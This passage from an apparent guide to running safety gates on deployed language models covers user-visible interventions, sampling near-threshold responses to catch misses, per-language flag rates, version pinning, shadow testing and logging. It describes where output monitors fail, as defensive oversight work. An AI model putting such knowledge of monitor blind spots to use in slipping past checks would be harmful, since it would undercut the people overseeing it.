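Users can appeal only if they know that the gate intervened. Fable 5's safeguards against using the model to develop rival AI systems were originally invisible to users. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic apologized and made them visible. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a more open arrangement for GPT-5.3-Codex. When a classifier sends a request to a weaker model, the request log shows which model answered, and users can report a mistake with a feedback command. At the time, many of these checks applied to whole accounts,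 so a wrong flag could affect more than one request. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

To find misses, someone has to read responses that the gate released. If the gate misses 10 harmful responses in a million, a reviewer who reads 1,000 random ones a day will find a miss about once every 100 days. Reading responses that scored just below the threshold is more productive. Suppose the gate releases a million responses a day, and the 10,000 highest-scoring ones include six of the ten misses. A reviewer who reads a random tenth of those 10,000 each day will find about four misses a week, each representing about ten in that group. Some harmful responses score very low, so the reviewer should also read a smaller random sample of the rest.

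This kind of review requires the company to keep responses for a while, which raises privacy concerns. Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for Fable 5 traffic partly to find false positives. It later announced a system that stores the data in infrastructure the customer controls.

The builder should break all these measures down by language and user group. In a language with 0.5% of the traffic, the gate would flag two or three responses a day. A doubled rate could easily go unnoticed in one day's count, but it would be clear over a week, with about 35 flags instead of 18. A low flag rate may mean that the gate is missing harm in that language, as HaloGuard's multilingual version often does in Hindi, so each language needs its own set of known harmful examples.

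### When the model or the guard changes

A change to the answering model or the guard can make earlier test results obsolete. A new model may phrase its answers differently or make different mistakes, and a probe will at least need a new threshold. A hosted classifier can also change without notice, as Perspective did. The builder should pin the version of every component where possible and rerun all the tests before changing a component.

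Testing a new gate on old examples may not be enough. Cunningham and colleagues warn that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can fit the gate to a limited set of cases. A new gate should therefore run in shadow alongside the old one. If the two disagree on 300 of a day's million responses, reviewers can read all 300 and see which gate was right more often. They will still miss any harmful responses that both gates passed.

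The log should record each response's scores, the thresholds, the versions of the model, guard and policy, and what the gate did. If another model answered, that model's name should appear next to the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded such switches only in a separate log entry, so outside testers measuring Fable 5 had to search the logs to find which answers came from Opus 4.8. A company that mixed up the two models could attribute the weaker one's mistakes to the stronger one, or blame a model update for a problem that the gate caused.
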